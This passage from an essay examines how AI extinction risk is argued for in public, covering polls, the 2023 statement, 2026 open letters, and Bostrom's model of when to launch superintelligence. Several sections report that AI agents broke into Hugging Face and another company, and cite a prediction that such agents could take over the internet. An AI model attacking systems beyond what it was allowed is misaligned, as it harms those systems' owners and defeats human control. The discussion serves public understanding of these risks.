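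The experiments also measured different things, which matters because people can believe in a danger without supporting a particular response to it. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent wanted to pause its development.

In one experiment with 1,200 Americans, the most effective message depended on the outcome measured. A fearful appeal about existential risk from AI raised people's sense of danger the most. A hopeful appeal produced the most support for regulation, partly because it made people think regulation would work, but the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

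Persuasion can look more or less effective depending on which action researchers measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked to an AI system that argued for a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In one study, they became 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, but only 6.1 points more likely to direct money they had earned for charity to the organisation behind the petition. Neither figure measures whether anyone would attend a meeting or change career, which is what Zabel wanted from the people she hoped to recruit.

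### The comparison nobody has run

The jobs test has little bearing on whether advocates should appeal to present or future lives. It compared job loss with extinction as reasons to worry about AI, while Nanda, Alexander and MacAskill disagreed about how to explain why extinction matters. Losing a job to AI is a present harm, and a person may care more about their job than about extinction no matter which explanation an advocate gives.

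To settle that, researchers would have to give every participant the same facts about AI, probability of catastrophe, likely date and request. One group would read that a catastrophe could kill them and everyone they love. Another would read that it would prevent all later generations from being born. A third would read both, and a fourth neither. A fifth group could read about their own grandchildren.

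The reminder that Schubert and colleagues used is closest to the second message, but they measured a moral judgement and did not test a matching message about the reader's own death. Ready Research once circulated a pitch for a project to test different messages about safeguarding humanity's future. A related proposal for a large survey of arguments about existential risk included one about the death of "everyone you know and love". No results from either seem to have appeared.

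Such an experiment would be affordable. If 10 per cent of people signed a petition after reading one message and 13 per cent after another, researchers would need about 1,800 people per message for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The four main groups would need about 7,200 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.

The more expensive part would be contacting the same people again months later, telling some of them that the danger had become less likely or more distant, and seeing whether those moved by fear left first, as MacAskill predicted.

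## Extinction warnings in public, 2023 to 2026

After 2022, the best-known public warnings about AI mostly left out philosophical arguments. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

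| Text | Whose lives are at stake | Request |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Not specified: extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later lives | Make the risk a global priority |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | Everyone on Earth | Stop anyone from building superintelligence |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | No mention of deaths, only of losing control of AI | Prepare the means to slow AI down |
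| Amodei's essay, 2026 | In its opening pages, mainly people alive today, as patients AI could cure and as possible victims of it | Improve AI models more slowly |

The warning became less explicit in 2026, while the requests became more specific.

### A sentence many people could sign

The signatories of the 2023 statement said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Philosophers, economists, physicists and experts on pandemics also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google. The organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction* that no executives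 from Meta had signed.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The organisers hoped a brief statement from respected people would make the subject easier to discuss.

The wording left out most of what the signatories might have disagreed about. It gave no reason why extinction would be bad, so a longtermist could sign for the sake of people who would never be born, and someone with a person-affecting view could sign for the eight billion who would die. Governments already try to prevent pandemics and nuclear war for the sake of their own citizens, so signatories could accept the comparison without holding unusual ethical views. They didn't have to agree on a probability or a date. The word "alongside"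 meant they didn't have to rank AI above other causes, which Lifland had thought might require caring about future people.

Signing the statement committed nobody to anything. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, and their companies went on building more capable systems. The signatures therefore could not show whether MacAskill was right to warn that agreement between longtermists and other people was fragile.

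In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. So people with very different outlooks could agree on a policy that would impose losses as well as on a general concern, although most of the losses would fall on AI companies and on people who would have benefited from the technology.

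### Everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. They want governments to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it. Their prediction is more definite than Alexander's 2022 warning that AI "might kill you and everyone you know."

If they are right, nobody needs a theory of future generations to want the ban. The near certainty also removes the difficulty with small probabilities, but readers have to accept a much stronger factual claim than Nanda's 1 per cent. The book became a bestseller. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry recommended it. Its sales and endorsements don't show how many readers it convinced, because people can buy or recommend a book without believing its title. Bostrom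 replied in 2026 that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

Soares has since said that the experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. He added that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. If the destruction of civilisation killed everyone, even a 2 per cent chance would mean 160 million expected deaths, and 20 per cent would mean 1.6 billion. So people who reject the book's title could still support very strict measures. The bridge is an imperfect comparison because drivers can usually take another route, while a long delay to AI could lead to the deaths of people it would have saved.

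### The employees' letter

Pacing the Frontier (2026) said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the request as one for help building tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

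The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior researchers at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters. By the evening of publication, 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google (including DeepMind) had signed, according to a count that used staff totals from LinkedIn.

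The letter mentions neither extinction nor deaths. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this was one reason so many important people signed, because they could support preparing for a slowdown without believing that one was already necessary or accepting a particular view of the danger. He would have liked the letter to be more explicit, but thought it was about as explicit as it could be without losing signatures.

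Soares was more critical. He objected that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He also disliked "To realize AI's potential" because it assumed that AI was a good thing that needed some extra care. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it. Soares's objection resembles Barnes's complaint about the funders' new names, since in both cases supporters might have reasons that the public does not hear.

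Some signatories gave their reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive". Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world. Another OpenAI employee assured readers who wanted faster AI that he still supported "eliminating death and disease" and would oppose a permanent pause. Nanda, who had urged people in 2022 to talk plainly about extinction, also signed, explaining that AI was progressing very fast and that having the option to slow it down was "obviously good".

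The 2026 letter went further than the 2023 statement in avoiding disagreement. Its signatories agreed on a capability governments should have but left open how bad things might get without it, whereas those who signed the 2023 statement had at least agreed on what they wanted to prevent. That may make the coalition harder to hold together once someone has to decide when to slow down.

### Amodei's appeal to patients

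Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the benefits of AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then warns that people could lose control of AI, that criminals and terrorists could use it for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that it could seriously disrupt the economy.

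These are mostly appeals to people alive now, but patients who need new treatments have a reason to want AI sooner, while everyone at risk from an accident has a reason to want it built more carefully. MacAskill had feared that people without longtermist values would notice the medical benefits and decide to speed AI up. Amodei noticed those benefits long ago but now wants to slow down. His reason appears to be that, as he writes, an extra year or two used for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk".

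Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first proposal. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and also promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

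*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He also rejects a fixed probability of disaster from AI, arguing that careful developers and governments can lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can make superintelligence safe with present methods. Both sides appeal to the survival of living people, and they disagree about what to do mainly because they disagree about these facts.

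### Why some people disagreed

Within days of the 2023 statement, Rethink Priorities polled US adults and found that 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) reports that people who disagreed often said other problems were more important or urgent. According to a summary in Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*, 43 per cent of younger people gave this reason, compared with 28 per cent of older people. Of those who disagreed, 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, about 9 per cent thought people would keep it under control, and 8 per cent thought it was not yet a threat.

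None of these objections concerns the moral standing of future generations. Yglesias had argued that the real dispute over AI risk was about facts, and most of the objections support him. But the complaint about other problems concerns priorities, which he had called "a little bit fake". People still made that complaint when longtermism was left out. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions and may invent plausible ones when asked.

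Many people evidently thought the world should take precautions against extinction from AI even though they considered it unlikely or far off. In 2023, only about 9 per cent of US adults thought it was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty.

### The old label and a newer one

Specialists in AI ethics made the complaint about priorities more forcefully. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter did not rely on longtermism. But Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the hypothetical risks in the letter came from longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignored the harm AI was already doing.

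In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that such warnings distract the public, though this may not hold for funders and officials. Events in 2026 also made the contrast between present and future harm less sharp. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another company that July, they did real harm through the kind of failure that people worried about catastrophe had predicted.

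People also continued to associate work on AI risk with longtermism after its funders changed their language. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article linked the fellows to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's "long-term risks", which critics feared would distract Congress from more immediate rules. Reporters could still find out who was paying for the work and learn the funder's reasons from its past statements.

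Some later critics attacked the prediction of disaster instead. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Amodei writes that people have also accused Anthropic of "doomerism". He uses the word himself in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent during the worries of 2023 and 2024. He thinks a backlash was inevitable because these people made extreme demands and used language that reminded him of religion and science fiction.

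These examples are too few to show which label was more common. But advocates cannot avoid being called "doomers" just by avoiding longtermism. Torres's 2022 critique was about valuing people who may never exist, so someone who argues only from present lives can reasonably say that it does not apply to them. But they are more open to the charge of doomerism, because the argument from present lives depends on a fairly high probability of disaster soon.

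### Opinion polls with the same wording

Polls that repeat a question are better evidence of a trend than polls that ask different ones. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, the total was 43 per cent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it had fallen to 36 per cent by the end of 2024.

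Three other pollsters have repeatedly asked more general questions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series. Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) reports on a similar Quinnipiac question about daily life.

| Opinion | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
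| AI could end the human race: very or somewhat concerned (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024 |
| AI in daily life: more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 |

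Concern about extinction fell for more than a year after the field's most prominent scientists and executives warned of it. The warnings may have kept concern from falling further, but they did not start a steady rise. YouGov found that concern began to rise again between March and June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

Concern has also split along political lines, which the national totals don't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent. Party politics seems a likelier cause of so large a gap than a more persuasive way of describing the risk, though such a description might appeal more to one side than the other. In September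 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump opposed it because he wanted America to lead the race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Polls from the months around the Hugging Face incident measured different things. In May and June 2026 The Argument, a magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. On 30 September Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The gap between these figures does not show that fear nearly tripled in about four months, because The Argument asked what people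 thought was likely, while Quinnipiac asked what concerned them, and a person can be very concerned about something unlikely. YouGov's question is similarly ambiguous, because it does not specify whether people should take the probability into account.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more feared that somebody would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, though they also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Amodei's essay fits these views much better than Yudkowsky and Soares's book, since he includes misuse among the main dangers and wants to slow AI without stopping it.

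### AI's progress and the Hugging Face attack

The public began to hear warnings of extinction at about the same time as it began to use capable AI. In Pew's series, concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, the largest change in five years. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and the statement on extinction followed in May 2023, so their effects cannot be separated in this series. In April 2023, before the statement, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Using AI may have made the danger easier to believe, or people already interested in AI may have read more about its risks.

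The reasons people inside the industry changed their minds are clearer, because several of them explained theirs. Amodei signed the 2023 statement but thought that slowing AI down then "made little sense", because the models of that time could not plan, deceive or attack computer systems well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers from them. The first reason he gives for changing his mind is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and neither reason involves a new view about whose lives matter.

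Altman had also signed in 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause the training of its own models. Mowshowitz said he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down before the attack, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models. These men had known the case for extinction risk for years, so better wording can hardly explain why they changed their minds that summer.

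The attack was not the only cause. Anthropic published research on AI improving itself in June 2026, and the creator of its programming tool, Claude Code, called that month for the main companies to consider a coordinated pause. OpenAI disclosed the attack only on 21 July, a week before the employees published their letter, which refers to the automation of research but not to the attack. But in early September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws cited AI models' recent behaviour as a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged AI companies to coordinate and warned of danger to the systems "that keep our society running".

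No pollster appears to have asked the public the same question just before and just after the attack became known, which would give a better idea of its effect. Even that comparison would not rule out an effect from earlier warnings, because people interpret an incident partly through what they have already heard. Someone who had never heard that AI could escape human control might have seen only an unusual break-in. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges that the attack is easy to dismiss. To explain why it frightened him, he asks readers to imagine more capable agents behaving the same way, and predicts that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

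## Bostrom's 2026 argument for speed from present lives

Amodei wants to slow AI down even though he expects it to cure most major diseases. Bostrom (2026) had already calculated, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, how long the world should wait for such cures if only people alive today count. Under many of his assumptions, the wait should be a few years at most, and under some there should be no wait, even with a substantial chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. MacAskill had predicted in 2022 that people without longtermist values would come to favour speed, but it was surprising that the calculations came from Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* had put safety ahead of speed for the sake of future lives.

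Unlike Barnett's case for faster AI, Bostrom's does not rely on extinction being unlikely. He grants high probabilities of disaster for the sake of argument and replies that everyone now alive is going to die anyway. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die of the disease without the operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

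### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person alive today has another 40 years to live. That is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average.

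Now let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

If medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* would have to be below one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

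Bostrom does not claim that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He told a critic that it would be "highly misleading" to describe his view that way, because the calculation shows only the effect on life expectancy. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives a slightly higher life expectancy than 40 certain years, but he notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, though he observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

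The critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years passes the same test, although almost everyone would find it monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, since it usually leaves nobody alive. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would also make people's lives very unequal. Both distinctions are reasonable, but his formula includes neither.

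*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also assumes that everybody gets the medicine. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires got it. The average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would fall to about 0.001 per cent. If one person in ten got the medicine, the highest risk worth taking would be 77 per cent.

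### How long to wait

The more useful model lets people choose when to launch. About 170,000 people die every day, so delay costs lives, but safety research may meanwhile make the launch less dangerous. Let *s* be the share of today's people who are still alive at the launch, and *p* the risk that the launch kills them. Expected remaining years of life are then

40 × (1 − *s*) + *s* × (1 − *p*) × 1,400.

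Bostrom assumes that one in 40 people dies each year until the launch, and that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the gain from lower risk exceeds the loss from deaths that year. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, which is about two percentage points. In the same year 2.5 per cent of people die, each of whom would have had an 80 per cent chance of a very long life if the launch had come first. That loss is also about two percentage points, so the gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best wait is only eight months.

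In general, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table combines that threshold with Bostrom's waiting times.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
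|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

This explains why both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research barely reduces the risk, people die while they wait and get almost nothing in return. If research is very fast, it finishes most of the job within a year or two. The long waits come from high starting risks combined with fairly slow progress. For example, if the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by a hundredth each year, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3, a misprint that a commenter caught by recalculating it.)

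If the recommended wait in Bostrom's model is three years today, it will be two years next year, because the risk will have fallen by then. One critic had worried that the model might still recommend three years next year, so the wait would never end.

More seriously, the model overstates how many people would die during a wait. It assumes that one in 40 people die each year, which means about 200 million of those now alive die in the first year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. If deaths start at their true rate and rise as people age, so that the average person still has 40 years left, the best wait in the example above is about eight years instead of eight months. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same rate of one in 40, so they also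 tend to favour launching too early.

### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Discounting later years in this way favours delay, because most of the benefit of superintelligence is centuries away and the danger is close. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 present years and the 40-year life about 18. The highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, and the best wait in the 20 per cent example rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

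The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also much better, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon. In Bostrom's version with a 3 per cent discount and life twice as good, the best choice in the 20 per cent example is again to launch at once. Making life a thousand times better would change little more, because people would then have so much to gain from the new era that they would mainly need to maximise their chance of reaching it. That still means waiting if the launch is dangerous enough.

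Bostrom then allows for caution by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before. If research again removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 8.4 years when it starts at 50. The cautious decision-maker therefore still launches with an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone in the first case and a 21 per cent chance in the second.

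### Hurry to the harbour, then pause

These models treat a year of waiting now the same as a year of waiting later. Bostrom then separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

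In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Research then reduces the risk by 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for another year, 5 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. After that, research reduces the risk too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer pause.

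If AGI is five years away, it can make sense to speed up its arrival to begin this productive pause sooner. With a 20 per cent risk and slow progress beforehand, the best plan in the model is to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. With an 80 per cent risk, it is better not to hurry, and to pause for 2.2 years at the end. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

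This advice depends on the assumed burst of progress. If research went equally fast throughout, a year of waiting before AGI would reduce the risk as much as a year afterwards. The assumption is plausible, but Bostrom guesses the rates and offers no measurements to support them. The advice also requires that somebody can stop at the right moment. By his own account, the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, much less than 1.3 years.

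He also adds safety tests to the model, which riskier systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is now to launch after repeated passes and wait after failures. With testing, the average launch comes earlier in one scenario (4.2 years instead of 6.3) and later in another (3.2 years instead of 1.3). He notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### What a pause could do to people now alive

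Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. His formula implies that if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left to live should be willing to launch at a risk of 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent. Giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an even earlier launch.

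The opposite view is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, so an early launch mostly endangers the young. Bostrom thinks people believe this because old age now often brings loneliness and bad health, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

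He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, apart from delaying cures:

- It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.
- Computer hardware might continue to improve, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends.
- Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it.
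- A temporary ban might become permanent.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer more attractive than a government ban, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He fears that a strictly enforced international ban would be the hardest to lift, but suggests that the United States and China might agree to stop large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance. A commenter replied that several of the dangers he lists are descriptions of a failed pause. Most of the dangers also have little to do with counting only present people, since a longtermist has just as much reason to fear a pause that leaves AI to reckless developers.

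### Bostrom in 2003 and Jones in 2024

Bostrom had already noted in *Astronomical Waste* that people with a person-affecting view might want advanced technology soon. In 2026 he kept his earlier figure of 40 remaining years per person and compared it with 1,400 years.

Bostrom had earlier told utilitarians who count future people that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 timing model, when the risk is about 20 per cent, the same reduction justifies a delay of about six months.

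Jones reached a related conclusion with a 2024 economic model. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. If that chance is 1 per cent, the total risk is about 10 per cent after ten years and 33 per cent after forty. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces death rates, the planner can accept a much higher total risk, because extra years of life remain valuable to people who are already rich.

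Jones's planner has to decide when to stop the AI because the danger lasts as long as it runs, whereas Bostrom's has to decide when to start it because the danger comes all at once and declines while people wait. In both models, the prospect of longer life makes a large risk seem worth taking.

### Replies from people who want to wait

Bostrom says he is not recommending a policy. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. When challenged, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting standpoint is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complex view, like a faction in a parliament of moral theories. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set that aside and said it "might never get done".

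In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called this a "deniability clause". He predicted that readers would take the paper as support for speed, and that Bostrom could then answer critics by saying he had only worked out what follows from one standpoint. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction on LessWrong, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible.

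Bostrom's wording gives the critics some support. In the copy on his website, he writes that "it becomes clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy he writes only that this "becomes plausible". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that Bostrom also states the comparison with surgery plainly, without reminding readers that it holds only if future people don't count.

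Habryka's main objection was to the standpoint itself. He compared it to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid death, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments are closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but Habryka was defending one of the many positions between the two. He agreed that governments care less about future people than about present ones, and denied only that they are indifferent to extinction.

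Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children, who have time to wait, is roughly balanced by concern for parents, who don't. This may be right about living relatives, but nothing similar offsets the wish to have grandchildren one day or the wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom accepted that the second wish belonged in the analysis he had put off.

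Häggström thought the comparison with surgery also left out consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a launch would put eight billion people at risk whether or not they agreed. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to approve first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom had told Kulveit that studying the trade-offs does not settle who should decide, and that he expected the actual decision to fall short of full legitimacy. The demand for consent is a strong objection to a company launching on its own, but a weaker argument for delay in general, because people who are dying now have not consented to wait either.

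### Replies from people who share the standpoint

One commenter on LessWrong welcomed the paper for acknowledging a harm that the forum's members usually avoid discussing. He argued that a pause would seriously harm billions of living people, including the readers' own parents, by slowing medical progress. Someone objected that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed the patients. He replied that forcibly stopping AI companies is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Bostrom avoids this dispute by treating a death from AI and a death from old age as equally bad in his calculations. Anyone who thinks that killing people is worse than failing to save them should require a lower risk before launching.

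The same commenter acknowledged that his support for speed depended "in large part on the risk being low". Another, who defended person-affecting views as sincere and unselfish, put the risk well above 50 per cent and pointed out that waiting several years is often the best option in Bostrom's own tables at that level of risk. So people who share the standpoint can still disagree about a pause if they estimate the risk differently.

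Others who accepted the focus on living people doubted that superintelligence was the only way to save them. One complained that Bostrom analyses eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life. Bostrom does calculate how long the best pause would be if it did. In his scenario with AGI already available and a 50 per cent risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. With a lower discount rate, it rises to 14.9 years. He told commenters that progress in this kind of medicine had been slow. Some suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thought there was a fair chance that cryonics already worked, but he expected very few people to use it.

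### The assumption that decides the answer

The table shows how changes to the simple timing model affect the best wait. The risk starts at 20 per cent, and research removes a tenth of it each year unless otherwise stated. Bostrom calculated the waits for the unchanged model, faster research and discounting, and a commenter tested the sacrifice for future generations. The other waits follow from the same equations.

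| Change to the model | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Life after the launch lasts a million years | 5 months |
| Life after the launch lasts 60 years | 11 years |
| Research removes half of the risk each year | 2.6 years |
| Future years count for 3% less per year | 2.6 years |
| Deaths start at today's true rate and rise with age | 8 years |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |
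| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years |

A figure much larger than 1,400 years hardly changes the best wait, which depends on whether people gain centuries or only a few decades. Nobody knows which is more likely. Some critics called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one claimed incorrectly that a million years would have made an immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases.

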